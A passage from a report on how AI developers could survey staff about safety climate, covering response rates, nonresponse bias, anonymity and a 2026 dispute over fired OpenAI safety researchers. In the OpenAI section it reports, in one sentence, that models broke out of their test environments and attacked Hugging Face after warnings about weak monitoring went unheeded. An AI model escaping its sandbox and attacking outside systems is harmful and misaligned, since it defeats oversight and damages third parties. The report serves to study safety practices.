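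Single questions about broader matters have some support too. Ramkissoon and colleagues compared the Canadian question about the psychological health and safety climate with 15 aspects of working life, and it was related to all of them in the expected direction. Respondents also used the whole range of answers, from "healthy/supportive" (15%) to "toxic" (5%), so the question distinguished between them. But the same people rated the climate and the other aspects of working life in one survey, and the researchers didn't check whether those who chose "toxic" were more likely to fall ill later.

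The main objection to surveying only one topic is that safety climate is broad, and a company can't tell in advance which part will matter. In the nuclear study, training quality had the strongest correlation of any dimension with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but one of the weakest in 2011 (−0.09).

Beus and colleagues also asked four experts to rate how much of safety climate each questionnaire left out. Scores from questionnaires that left out more were less strongly related to earlier injuries. This pattern did not appear for later injuries, perhaps because the questionnaires compared with later injuries differed less in how much they covered. Overall, a single question seems defensible for asking about a concrete matter, but much less so for measuring safety climate.

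### Privacy climate among software developers

The study closest to AI developers is about privacy. In *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) used an online panel in 2020 to survey 156 US residents who worked in software or information systems development. They adapted an established safety climate questionnaire, with items such as "Management is sincere in its efforts to ensure end-users data privacy". They also asked how often respondents used practices that protect privacy, such as restricting access to personal data.

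The correlation between climate and practices was 0.40, higher than the figures for injuries. The direct link was only 0.02 when the statistical model also included people's attitudes to privacy and how important they considered the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Ayalon and colleagues conclude that a good privacy climate makes developers care more about privacy, and that those who care more do more to protect it. These two links were 0.41 and 0.35, so the indirect link was about 0.41 × 0.35 = 0.14.

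This is plausible, but the survey covered a single period, so it can't show what caused what. Developers who already care about privacy might choose employers that do too, or might notice more of what their managers do about it. Some of the questions also overlapped. The strongest link in the model (0.70) was between the GDPR's perceived importance and privacy practices, but one of the GDPR items was "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information". Agreeing with this is close to reporting a practice, so the link is partly between similar questions.

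A good climate score can also coexist with a bad practice. Although 79% of respondents agreed that management sincerely tried to ensure that personal data was used only for purposes users had approved, 43% said they occasionally or often collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later. Ayalon and colleagues left this practice out of the final model because it was the opposite of protecting privacy. The climate questions worked fairly well as a scale when adapted from safety to software privacy, but this doesn't show that they predict what developers do.

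### When the same person answers everything

Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge that what developers report may differ from what they do. When the same person rates both the climate and the practices in one sitting, the two scores may also correlate even if climate has no effect on practices. A good mood, a wish to look like a responsible professional, or a tendency to agree with survey statements can raise both scores.

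A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Let s be the share of the variation in each score that comes from such a general tendency, and suppose it is unrelated to the real climate or practices:

apparent correlation = (1 − s) × true correlation + s

If s is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.20 appears as 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.40, and a true correlation of zero appears as 0.25. These numbers are an illustration, and nobody knows how much of the correlation in the privacy study arose this way.

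The safety research shows a similar gap. According to Morrow and colleagues, meta-analyses found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 between climate and employees' self-reported safe behaviour, but only −0.22 to −0.39 between climate and accidents or injuries. Inflation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Climate affects accidents mainly by changing how people behave, so its link with behaviour should be stronger even without inflation. Self-reports can also weaken a correlation, for example when people forget incidents.

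An AI developer can avoid most of the inflation by taking outcomes from its records instead of its survey. If it has no suitable records, it could randomly choose half of each team to rate the climate and ask the other half about practices. One person's mood then can't affect both scores. In a team of ten, however, each score would come from at most five people.

### What AI developers could test

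Comparing whole companies won't work for now because there are too few of them. A study would need about 85 companies for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.30. With the 21 companies that have signed the whole EU Code, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.43 to be statistically significant, and with the six in AIWI's survey, stronger than about −0.81. Morrow and colleagues mention an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had the same problem. Its correlations were in the expected direction but not significant.

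The incidents are also hard to compare. One company may publish a report when a model breaks into an outside system during a test, while another records the same kind of event as a failed test and keeps it private. Fear can also keep staff from reporting incidents. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries unreported, partly because they fear punishment. An AI developer with frightened staff could therefore have a low climate score and no recorded incidents, and the survey would seem inaccurate even though it had measured the climate correctly.

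No published series appears to compare staff scores at an AI developer with later incidents. A developer could build one internally by comparing teams and using events that happen often enough to count. Some evidence supports using these more immediate outcomes. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin that Morrow and colleagues describe, a group's safety climate affected motivation and, through it, safe behaviour. Behaviour predicted the following year's accidents, although climate itself did not.

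The table lists some outcomes that an AI developer could use. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tested survey scores against any of them at an AI developer.

| Outcome | Possible source | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a raised concern to a decision | Reporting system | Frightened staff may raise only trivial concerns, which managers can settle quickly |
| Share of required safety tests finished before release | Release records | Managers may shorten the list of required tests |
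| Share of alarming test results that somebody investigates | Automatic test logs | An investigation may be a formality |
| Launches delayed after a bad test result | Release schedule | Teams with less risky models need fewer delays |

The number of concerns staff raise is a poor outcome measure on its own, because a high number could mean that people feel safe to speak or that a lot is going wrong. The time taken to decide on a concern is easier to interpret, but it covers only the concerns that somebody dared to raise. Alarming test results avoid this problem if software logs them automatically. The company could then measure how long each team takes to investigate them, and ask someone outside the team to judge whether the investigation answered the question.

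For example, a developer could survey its teams in March and measure their investigation times from April to September. It should also control for each team's investigation times in the six months before the survey. Otherwise, if a team has always been slow and its members know it, their answers would appear to predict delays that the company could already see in its logs.

To detect a correlation of −0.30, the developer would need about 85 teams, or more if the alarming results are rare. Only the largest developers have that many teams working on models, so smaller ones would have to pool their data. Even a good result from a single company would apply only to differences between its teams. Because those teams all work under the same executives, the result couldn't show whether a company with a higher overall score is safer than its competitors.

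## Does a shorter survey get more people to answer?

A shorter survey usually gets more people to answer, but the gain varies a lot and is sometimes zero. Most experiments on survey length compare a fairly long questionnaire with a very long one, whereas an AI developer would be choosing between a survey that takes one minute and one that takes about fifteen. Length can affect whether people start a survey, whether they finish it, and how carefully they answer.

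### Starting

People decide whether to start a survey before they see the questions, so the announced length matters most at this stage. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) report in *Surely Shorter is Better?* that the survey ran among volunteers in Croatia, and that 75% started when told 10 minutes, 65% when told 20 and 62% when told 30. Most of the drop was therefore between 10 and 20 minutes.

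Not every experiment has found that shorter surveys get more responses. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (2023), a review by the health research network Cochrane, includes a trial in which 2,358 people were told that an online questionnaire would take either 10 or 30 minutes. The 30-minute group responded slightly more often, though the difference could be chance.

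### How much response rises overall

The Cochrane review pooled 72 randomised trials of shorter postal questionnaires and five of shorter electronic ones. Shorter electronic questionnaires multiplied the odds of a response (the number of people who answer divided by the number who don't) by 1.51. If half of an AI developer's staff would answer a long survey, the same effect would raise the odds from 1 to 1.51, which is a response rate of about 60%.

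That estimate is uncertain. The multiplier could plausibly be between 1.06 and 2.16, which would mean a response rate between 51% and 68%. Results also varied across the five trials far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen at one company.

Individual experiments show how much the gain varies. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, surveyed residents of Gothenburg, Sweden. *Does length of questionnaire matter?* (2000) covers women aged 70 and over at an English general practice, and *Reducing questionnaire length did not improve physician response rate* (2014) covers doctors. The table also includes a 2007 web survey by Marcus and others, which Hanson and colleagues describe.

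| Study | Longer version | Shorter version | Gain in response from the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and others | 359 items | 91 items | 12 points (19% to 31%) |
| *Does length of questionnaire matter?* | 7 pages | 4 pages | 9 points (40% to 49%) |
| Hanson and colleagues | 274 questions | 182 questions | 4 points (34% to 38%) |
| Sandelin | 205 questions | 149 questions | 2.7 points |
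| *Reducing questionnaire length did not improve physician response rate* | 4 double pages | 2 double pages | No improvement |

Small cuts may not raise the response rate. In the English practice, a five-page version did as well as the four-page one. Halving the questionnaire didn't get more of the doctors to answer, and they are perhaps the group most like AI engineers, since they are busy professionals answering questions about their own work. However, theirs was a postal survey about end-of-life decisions, so the comparison is rough.

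In *Response Burden and Questionnaire Length*, Rolstad, Adler and Rydén (2011) pooled 20 studies and found lower response to longer questionnaires. They could not separate the effect of length from that of content, since a shorter questionnaire usually has different content too. They recommend choosing a questionnaire for its content. Hanson and colleagues add that only six of those studies found a significant drop on their own, although a small study can easily miss a real effect.

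Interest in the topic may matter as much as length. In one trial in the Cochrane review, the odds of response were 1.85 times as high with a more interesting electronic questionnaire. Many people at AI developers have strong opinions about the risks of AI, so ten questions about decisions they have witnessed might get more people to answer than three vague ones.

### Finishing and answering with care

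Some people start a survey and give up. Galesic's *Dropouts on the Web* cites an average drop-out of about 15% for web surveys sent to people on a list, though that figure dates from the early 2000s. Each extra question gives people another chance to leave. As an illustration, if 0.5% of the remaining respondents left at every question, 98.5% would finish three questions and about 82% would finish 40.

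Drop-out is less regular in practice. In the Austrian experiment by Hanson and colleagues, 13% of online respondents gave up on the shorter version and 12% on the longer one. The incentives were unusual, though. Every household received €5 with the invitation, and respondents who completed the survey got a voucher for €10 or €25.

People also answer less carefully as a survey goes on. Galesic and Bosnjak randomized the order of question blocks, so any difference between early and late answers came from the questions' position, not their content. Later answers were faster, shorter and more uniform.

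Giving the same answer to every item can distort a safety climate score. Suppose an engineer stops reading and ticks "agree" for every item on the NOSACQ-50. Because 21 items are negatively worded and scored in reverse, she scores 3 on 29 items and 2 on the other 21, for an average of about 2.6 out of 4. She would get the same score at an excellent company and at a terrible one, so careless answers make the two companies' scores more alike.

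The risk that respondents tire and answer carelessly is probably not a strong reason to shorten a questionnaire that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Hanson and colleagues compared two versions of a survey in Austria, with announced lengths of 35 and 50 minutes. Respondents skipped about three of the 121 questions compared in both versions, and their answers to 21 similar items near the end were equally varied. An AI developer can reduce the remaining risk by asking the most important questions first, or by randomizing the order so that the same items don't always come last.

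AIWI's five-minute core survey with an optional extension fits this evidence well, because people who would refuse a longer survey can still answer the core.

### Asking more often

A one-minute monthly survey takes an employee as much time a year as a single twelve-minute questionnaire, but the employee has to decide twelve times whether to take part. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment by Peytchev and others in which a single 30-minute survey got a higher response rate than the same survey split into two 15-minute parts. They also mention a 1977 analysis by Bradburn, who listed four sources of burden on respondents: length, effort, stress and frequency.

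A small trial in the Cochrane review suggests the opposite. Some of its 431 participants received questionnaires after 1, 6 and 12 months, and others received only the last one. The odds of response were 1.69 times as high in the group with three questionnaires, but the plausible range (0.93 to 3.06) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Three questionnaires in a year is also far fewer than some companies send.

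If response rates fall over repeated surveys, staff may have survey fatigue, or they may have noticed that nothing happened after the last one. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, a guide for hospitals in New South Wales, addresses both causes. It advises against running a safety culture survey at the same time as other staff surveys, and it says teams are more likely to engage with future projects once they have seen their participation lead to real change. The advice is sensible, but it is not based on a study that separates the two causes, and no such study of safety surveys seems to exist.

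A large AI developer could test whether people stop responding because they are tired of frequent surveys or because they hear nothing about the results. It could randomly assign some teams to a quarterly survey and others to a yearly one, then have a manager tell half the teams in each group what was done in response. If response rates fell only in the quarterly teams that heard nothing, fatigue alone would be a poor explanation. The company would have to act on the other teams' results eventually, since withholding a safety improvement for an experiment would be hard to justify.

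A falling response rate can also create a false trend. Suppose 700 of 1,000 employees view the safety climate favourably, 300 don't, and nobody changes their mind all year. In the first quarter, 60% of each group answer, so the favourable score is 70%. By the fourth quarter, 100 of the 180 critics who answered the first time have stopped answering. The respondents are now 420 satisfied employees and 80 critics, so the score is 84%. The company would see a 14-point improvement even though only the mix of respondents had changed.

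### The NHS's long and short surveys

England's National Health Service (NHS) asks its staff some of the same questions in a long annual survey and a short, more frequent one. The annual NHS Staff Survey covers many subjects, including morale and patient safety. Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure* gives a response rate of 49% for autumn 2025 (766,285 of about 1.5 million people), two percentage points lower than the year before.

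The short survey is NHS England's *National Quarterly Pulse Survey (NQPS)*. Every trust, a local organisation that runs hospitals and other services, must ask all its staff nine questions in January, April and July. The Staff Survey takes its place in the autumn. All nine questions come from the Staff Survey and cover aspects of engagement such as motivation and whether staff feel involved.

| | Staff Survey | Quarterly pulse survey |
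|---|---|---|
| Questions | The nine on engagement, plus many more | Nine |
| Frequency | Once a year | Three times a year |
| Time allowed | September to November | One month |
| Whom trusts must ask | All eligible staff | All staff |
| National response rate | 49% in 2025 | None readily available |

Without a response rate for the pulse survey, there is nothing to compare with the annual survey's rate. Even with one, the comparison would not isolate the effect of length. NHS England's *National Quarterly Pulse Survey data* warns that the surveys are not directly comparable, because they differ in sampling, timing and how analysts process and adjust the data, among other things. The annual survey also stays open for longer, so people have more time to reply and organisers have more time to remind them. The two-point fall in 2025 can't be attributed to the pulse surveys either, because many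 other things changed in the NHS that year.

Response rates also vary widely when the questionnaire stays much the same. NHS England (2026), which oversees the service, gave its own employees the Staff Survey's core questions, and 9,900 of the 14,981 eligible people (66%) responded. That is 17 percentage points above the national rate, a bigger gap than any in the experiments on length. One likely reason is that most of its employees work at a desk, whereas many nurses and ambulance crews have little time at a computer during a shift. AI developers' staff also work at computers, so the higher rate may be more realistic for them.

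An AI developer with 1,000 employees could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning 500 to a nine-item survey and the other 500 to a 40-item questionnaire that starts with the same nine items. Both groups would get their surveys in the same week, with the same reminders. A difference in response rate of more than about six percentage points would then be hard to explain by chance. The company could also compare the two groups' answers to the nine shared items.

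### Response rates and bias

A high response rate leaves less room for bias, but it does not show how much bias there is. That also depends on how different the people who stay silent are:

bias = share who did not answer × (favourable score of those who answered − favourable score of those who did not)

A survey with a higher response rate can be more misleading than one with a lower rate. Suppose 80% of the answers are favourable in each of two surveys. If 45% of staff respond to the first and 60% of the rest are favourable, it overstates the favourable share of all staff by 0.55 × 20, or 11 points. If 75% respond to the second but only 20% of the rest are favourable, it overstates the share by 0.25 × 60, or 15 points.

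The company doesn't know what employees who didn't respond think, but it can calculate the lowest and highest possible share of all employees with a favourable view. If 450 of 1,000 employees respond and 80% of them are favourable, there are 360 favourable answers. The true figure would be 36% (360 of 1,000) if the other 550 all had an unfavourable view, and 91% (910 of 1,000) if they all had a favourable one. The table repeats this calculation for other response rates.

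| Response rate | Favourable answers | Lowest possible true figure | Highest possible true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 24% | 94% |
| 45% | 360 | 36% | 91% |
| 55% | 440 | 44% | 89% |
| 75% | 600 | 60% | 85% |

These bounds assume only that respondents answered truthfully. The gap between them equals the share of staff who did not respond. The Clinical Excellence Commission recommends a response rate of at least 30%, which is reasonable for starting a discussion on a hospital ward but would be far too low for an AI developer that wanted to assure a regulator that most of its staff felt able to speak up.

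If 45% of people would answer a long questionnaire, the average effect in the Cochrane review implies that about 55% would answer a shorter one. The range between the bounds would then shrink from 55 percentage points to 45, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

A company can also raise its response rate in ways that make the answers worse. In one postal trial in the Cochrane review, a veiled threat in the follow-up letters doubled the odds of response. Managers at an AI developer might get a similar result by pressing employees by name to respond, but some of those employees would then give the answers they think their manager wants.

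### Narrowing the range

The extremes are unlikely, and a company can use three checks to get a better estimate. The examples below all start from one survey, in which 450 of 1,000 people answered, 360 of them favourably.

The easiest way to check whether non-respondents differ from respondents is to compare early and late answers, on the theory that people who needed a reminder are more like those who never answered. Suppose 300 people answered before the reminder, 84% of them favourably, and 150 answered after it, 72% favourably. If the 550 who never answered were like the late group, the figure for all 1,000 people surveyed would be about 76% favourable. This check wrongly treats people who answered late because they were on holiday as reluctant, and it leaves out anyone who refuses on principle.

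Checking response rates by team can also show whether the overall score is skewed towards some teams. Suppose the company has 600 people in product teams and 400 in research. In the product teams, 350 people answered and 86% of them were favourable. In research, 100 answered and 59% were favourable. Product staff are 60% of the workforce but 78% of the respondents. Weighting each group by its real size lowers the overall score from 80% to about 75%. This correction assumes that the researchers who didn't answer think like those who did, which may be wrong.

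The same check works for seniority, length of service and other details in staff records. *In Search of Differences in the Perception of Safety Climate by Employees* (Znajmiecka, Roszko-Wójtowicz and Stasiła-Sieradzka, 2022) reports on a Polish manufacturing site where respondents were chosen in proportion to the size of each department and type of position. Ordinary workers gave the lowest overall scores, so a survey that reached too few of them would have overstated the site's average. A shorter questionnaire may not correct such an imbalance. In Austria, people under 30 made up 10% or 11% of the respondents to each version but 18% of the population.

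Splitting the results into very small groups can identify people. The Clinical Excellence Commission requires at least eight respondents in a group to report its results separately. An AI developer can still check smaller teams' response rates without looking at their scores.

The strongest check is to follow up a random sample of those who did not answer. For example, an outside researcher could contact 60 of the 550 and ask them only the most important question. Suppose 48 reply and 30 of them are favourable. Depending on the views of the 12 who still refuse, between 50% and 70% of the sample would be favourable. The figure for the whole company would then be between about 64% and 75%, or between about 57% and 81% after allowing for chance in a sample of 60. Even the wider of these ranges is less than half as wide as the original, which was 36% to 91%.

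The difficulty is knowing whom to contact. The researcher could keep a list of who has answered, separate from the answers, but staff may not believe the two are separate. Alternatively, the researcher could keep the survey fully anonymous and ask a random sample of all staff whether they answered. This takes more conversations, and some people will say they answered when they didn't.

### What silence may mean

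Staff who don't answer may be busy, new, content or uninterested. They may also fear that the company will identify them, or believe that nothing will change. Depending on the reasons, their absence could make the score too high or too low, so it would be wrong either to treat them all as critics or to ignore them all.

Distrust matters most when it is related to what the survey measures, as when safety researchers ignore the invitation because they have lost faith in management. A follow-up survey by the employer won't solve this, because people who feared the first survey will fear the second too.

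A company can look for distrust by comparing the response rate for its safety survey with the rate for a survey on a harmless topic. If 70% of a team answer questions about the office canteen and only 35% answer questions about safety, lack of time is an unlikely explanation. The team may simply be more interested in the canteen, but if the gap appears in one team and not in others, the company should find out why.

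A promise of confidentiality may get more people to answer. In a trial with 25,000 people in the Cochrane review, it multiplied the odds of response to a postal questionnaire by 1.33. In two smaller trials, anonymity made no clear difference. The review covers people such as patients, students and accountants. Most of them had less to fear from the sender than an employee has from an employer, so both results may be a poor guide to a survey at an AI developer.

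Using an outside surveyor may not raise the response rate. In the Cochrane review, a university's name raised response to postal questionnaires, but the two trials of electronic questionnaires found no such gain, and response was if anything lower. Staff would still need a reason to believe that the surveyor will keep their answers from the company. For instance, before answering, they could read a contract that forbids the company from seeing individual responses.

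## Will staff answer candidly?

When deciding how candidly to answer a survey, an employee at an AI developer may consider whether anyone could trace her answers and whether a bad score would harm her or her manager. In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute at OpenAI gave staff there new reasons to worry about both.

### Anonymous or confidential?

A survey is anonymous if nobody, including whoever runs it, can connect an answer to a person, and confidential if somebody could make the connection but has promised not to reveal it. If each employee gets a personal link, so that the company can send reminders and stop people from answering twice, the survey is confidential at best, even if the invitation calls it anonymous.

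An employer can break a promise of confidentiality under pressure, for example when hunting for a leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. Nothing suggests that the company also looked at survey answers, but an employee who has read about the phones may not trust it to keep those answers confidential.

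Experiments with students suggest that anonymity makes people more willing to admit things but also less careful. In *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000), the researchers knew which students had cheated. About three quarters of those students admitted it when the questionnaire was anonymous, but only about a quarter did when it was confidential. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of college students in which complete anonymity sometimes increased the number of embarrassing answers but consistently made answers less accurate.

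An engineer who criticises her managers has more to lose than a student in an experiment, so anonymity could matter more to her. This is hard to test, because most safety climate items ask for a judgement about the workplace, and researchers have no true answers to compare with hers. The trials of anonymity mentioned earlier don't settle the question either, because they measured whether people responded, not whether they were honest.

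A coin can protect people even if the company sees every answer. Suppose the question is "Have you held back a concern about one of our models in the past six months?" Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she must answer yes. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. A yes then proves nothing about her, but the company can still estimate the total:

share who held back = 2 × share who said yes − 1

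Randomised response lets staff admit that they have held something back without revealing it individually. Each person flips a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 62% say yes, about 24% have held something back, because the coin accounts for about 50 of every 62 yeses and the other 12 come from the 50 people who answered truthfully. The method is much less precise than a direct question, and it is useless for a team of six. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with about 8 for a direct question.

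### How to find one person in the data

Suppose an AI developer with 1,000 employees asks them in a survey for their department (five options), level (four), length of service (four) and office (three). There are 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 possible combinations, an average of about four people each. People aren't spread evenly, so many combinations will contain just one person. For example, there may be only one senior manager in safety research who works in London and has been with the company for more than five years. Anyone with the survey responses and a staff list could work out which answers were hers.

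Companies can reduce this risk by asking fewer background questions and by not reporting results for small groups. Withholding those results protects the staff most likely to see a dangerous result, but it also obscures their answers. Under the Clinical Excellence Commission's minimum of eight respondents, a team of six that tests models for dangerous behaviour would get no report of its own, and its answers would hardly affect the company's overall score. If five such teams, 30 people in all, switched from favourable to unfavourable answers, that score would fall by three percentage points.

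It doesn't always protect them, either. In this example, a research department has three teams, and the company withholds the result of the smallest.

| Group | People who answered | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 60 | 45 (75%) |
| Training team | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Infrastructure team | 24 | 20 (83%) |
| Safety testing team | 6 | Withheld |

Subtracting the two published teams' figures from the department's leaves the safety team, with 60 − 30 − 24 = 6 people and 45 − 24 − 20 = 1 favourable answer. Its manager can therefore work out that five of her six staff did not answer favourably. If there had been no favourable answers left, she would have known this about every one of them. Publishing only rounded percentages wouldn't prevent this, because 20 is the only number out of 24 that rounds to 83%.

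The company could withhold the infrastructure team's result as well. Readers could then work out by subtraction only that 21 of the 30 people in the two teams answered favourably, and anywhere from none to six of them could be on the safety team. Infrastructure staff would lose a report that was safe to publish on its own. Somebody also has to check all the reports together, since a breakdown by office could reveal a result withheld from the breakdown by team.

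Alternatively, an outside researcher could read the small teams' answers and tell the board only whether any of the five safety teams fell below a threshold set in advance. The board would then know if there was a problem, but not which team had it.

### A linked monthly pulse or a yearly questionnaire?

A pulse survey is linked if the surveyor can follow each person's answers from month to month. Linking shows whether results changed because individuals changed their minds or because different people responded. But it also builds a history that can identify someone. For example, an engineer on parental leave from March to July leaves a five-month gap, which may be the only one like it in her department. Over twelve monthly surveys, there are 4,096 possible patterns of participation, even without considering the answers.

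Monthly team results can reveal how one person answered, even without linking. Suppose nine people answer in March, six of them favourably. One then leaves, and in April the other eight answer, again six favourably. Unless somebody else changed their mind, the person who left had answered unfavourably. Annual reporting gives far fewer chances for this kind of subtraction, and the result is harder to interpret because more people come and go between reports.

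A yearly full questionnaire reveals more at once if somebody identifies a respondent, because one row of the file may hold 50 answers. Written comments are especially risky because colleagues may recognise a meeting that someone describes. But a monthly three-item pulse that links each person's answers over time collects 36 answers per person a year, so its file is not much smaller. The linked pulse therefore seems riskier. A company could reduce the risk by tracking large teams instead of individuals, or by having an outsider hold the codes that link the answers and delete those codes every year.

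### OpenAI in the autumn of 2026

In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in the New York Times on 29 September, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives to say they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some AI development. In his reply as printed, he does not address the emails themselves.

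Two days later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that what people inside and outside the company had heard about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal the month before could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed.

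OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and told the Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

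David Robinson resigned soon afterwards and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He criticised its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

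Robinson was writing about culture in the strict sense. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him on the company's "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". People who share a basic assumption like this tend not to notice it, so a questionnaire would probably have missed it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible.

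The dispute continued into November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI, among other things, whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, with answers due by 13 November. Later, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express) cited five people who said staff had been complaining about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

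### Testimony and measurement

All of this evidence is testimony, which can establish that something happened at least once but not how common it is. The emails that the Times journalists saw are stronger evidence of an unheeded warning than any survey score. But two employees wrote them, and nobody knows how many others raised a concern and got a good answer.

The claim about frightened colleagues is also second-hand. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were telling him they were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. People who contact a dismissed colleague probably sympathise with him, so he may hear disproportionately from critics, but the most frightened employees may avoid contacting him. Both sides also have an interest in being believed.

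Silence is no easier to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, acting on legal advice, or unaware of the facts. At Anthropic, by contrast, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior researchers publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, the colleague who had resigned in September with that warning. This shows that those two felt able to speak, but it is little evidence that a junior engineer would.

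The testimony suggests that a survey should ask whether staff are heard when they raise concerns, as well as whether they feel free to raise them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Frenkel and colleagues describe employees who raised concerns without result. These accounts can both be true. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff might have given excellent answers to the EU's three statements, which cover comfort, channels and the safety framework, while executives put release dates ahead of their warnings.

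A survey in October 2026 could have made the climate look better or worse than it was. The climate could have looked too good if frightened staff gave safe answers or did not reply. The score would also have risen if critics had left the company.

It could also have made the climate look too bad. Some staff might have answered out of anger at the dismissals, or reported discomfort because of the news even though their own manager listened to them as well as ever. That reaction might have faded within weeks, or it might have been an accurate response to a lasting change. To distinguish the two, a company would need answers to the same items from before the dismissals and from several months after. A regular pulse survey would provide those, whereas a yearly questionnaire might have been run in January. Questions about events would also help, such as whether anyone on the team had raised a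 concern since the last survey and what happened as a result.

### What 1,134 signatures show

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies began signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan describes as a call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The programmer akrolsmir copied the public list of signatories on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of its 1,134 entries, 867 gave a name and 267 (24%) were anonymous. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62).

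If the signatures are genuine, at least 330 people at OpenAI supported the statement in July, and Korbak and colleagues later put the number at 394. A handful of interviews could not show that much support. The signatures don't set a useful maximum, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or agreed but been afraid to sign. In a post that thezvi quotes, Wang guessed that about 1,400 signatories made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies. If she was right, support could have been anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

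The 24% is not a reliable measure of fear, because people have other reasons to hide their names. They may dislike publicity, or may not want clients or relatives to know their views. The figure also leaves out the most frightened people, who presumably didn't sign even anonymously. If a company's staff were all too scared to sign, the absence of anonymous signatures would wrongly suggest that they weren't afraid.

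Signing the statement by name didn't necessarily take courage either. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, so employees at those companies could sign without contradicting the boss and might even have felt some pressure to join in. The statement was also about the pace of the whole industry. Someone who wants AI development to slow down may or may not be comfortable telling her own manager about a failed test.

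The anonymous entries show the signatory's employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta". If the organisers checked where people worked, they probably know who at least some of the anonymous signatories are, so those signatures are confidential but not strictly anonymous. An anonymous signatory at Anthropic is fairly safe among hundreds of colleagues, but the four largest groups account for 1,116 entries and only 18 came from other employers. An anonymous signatory at a small company would be much easier to identify.

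In 2024, several current OpenAI employees anonymously signed an open letter about AI safety because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). In November 2023, 95% of staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just removed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four employees known for their concerns about safety who appear not to have signed. When nearly everyone signs in public, others can see who refused, so such a letter is weak evidence of what people would write in private.

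### Shares, bonuses and regulators

Many employees of AI developers own shares in their company. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was targeting more than $1 trillion. If a leaked survey lowered the share price by 1%, an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000. In a company of 1,000 people, her own answer would change the survey score by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she has little financial reason to lie. But she may want her colleagues to keep their complaints quiet, and they may notice that she does.

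Shares can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. The practice dated to at least 2019, and OpenAI dropped it after it became public in 2024. Employees who remember it might reasonably wonder what other conditions their contracts contain.

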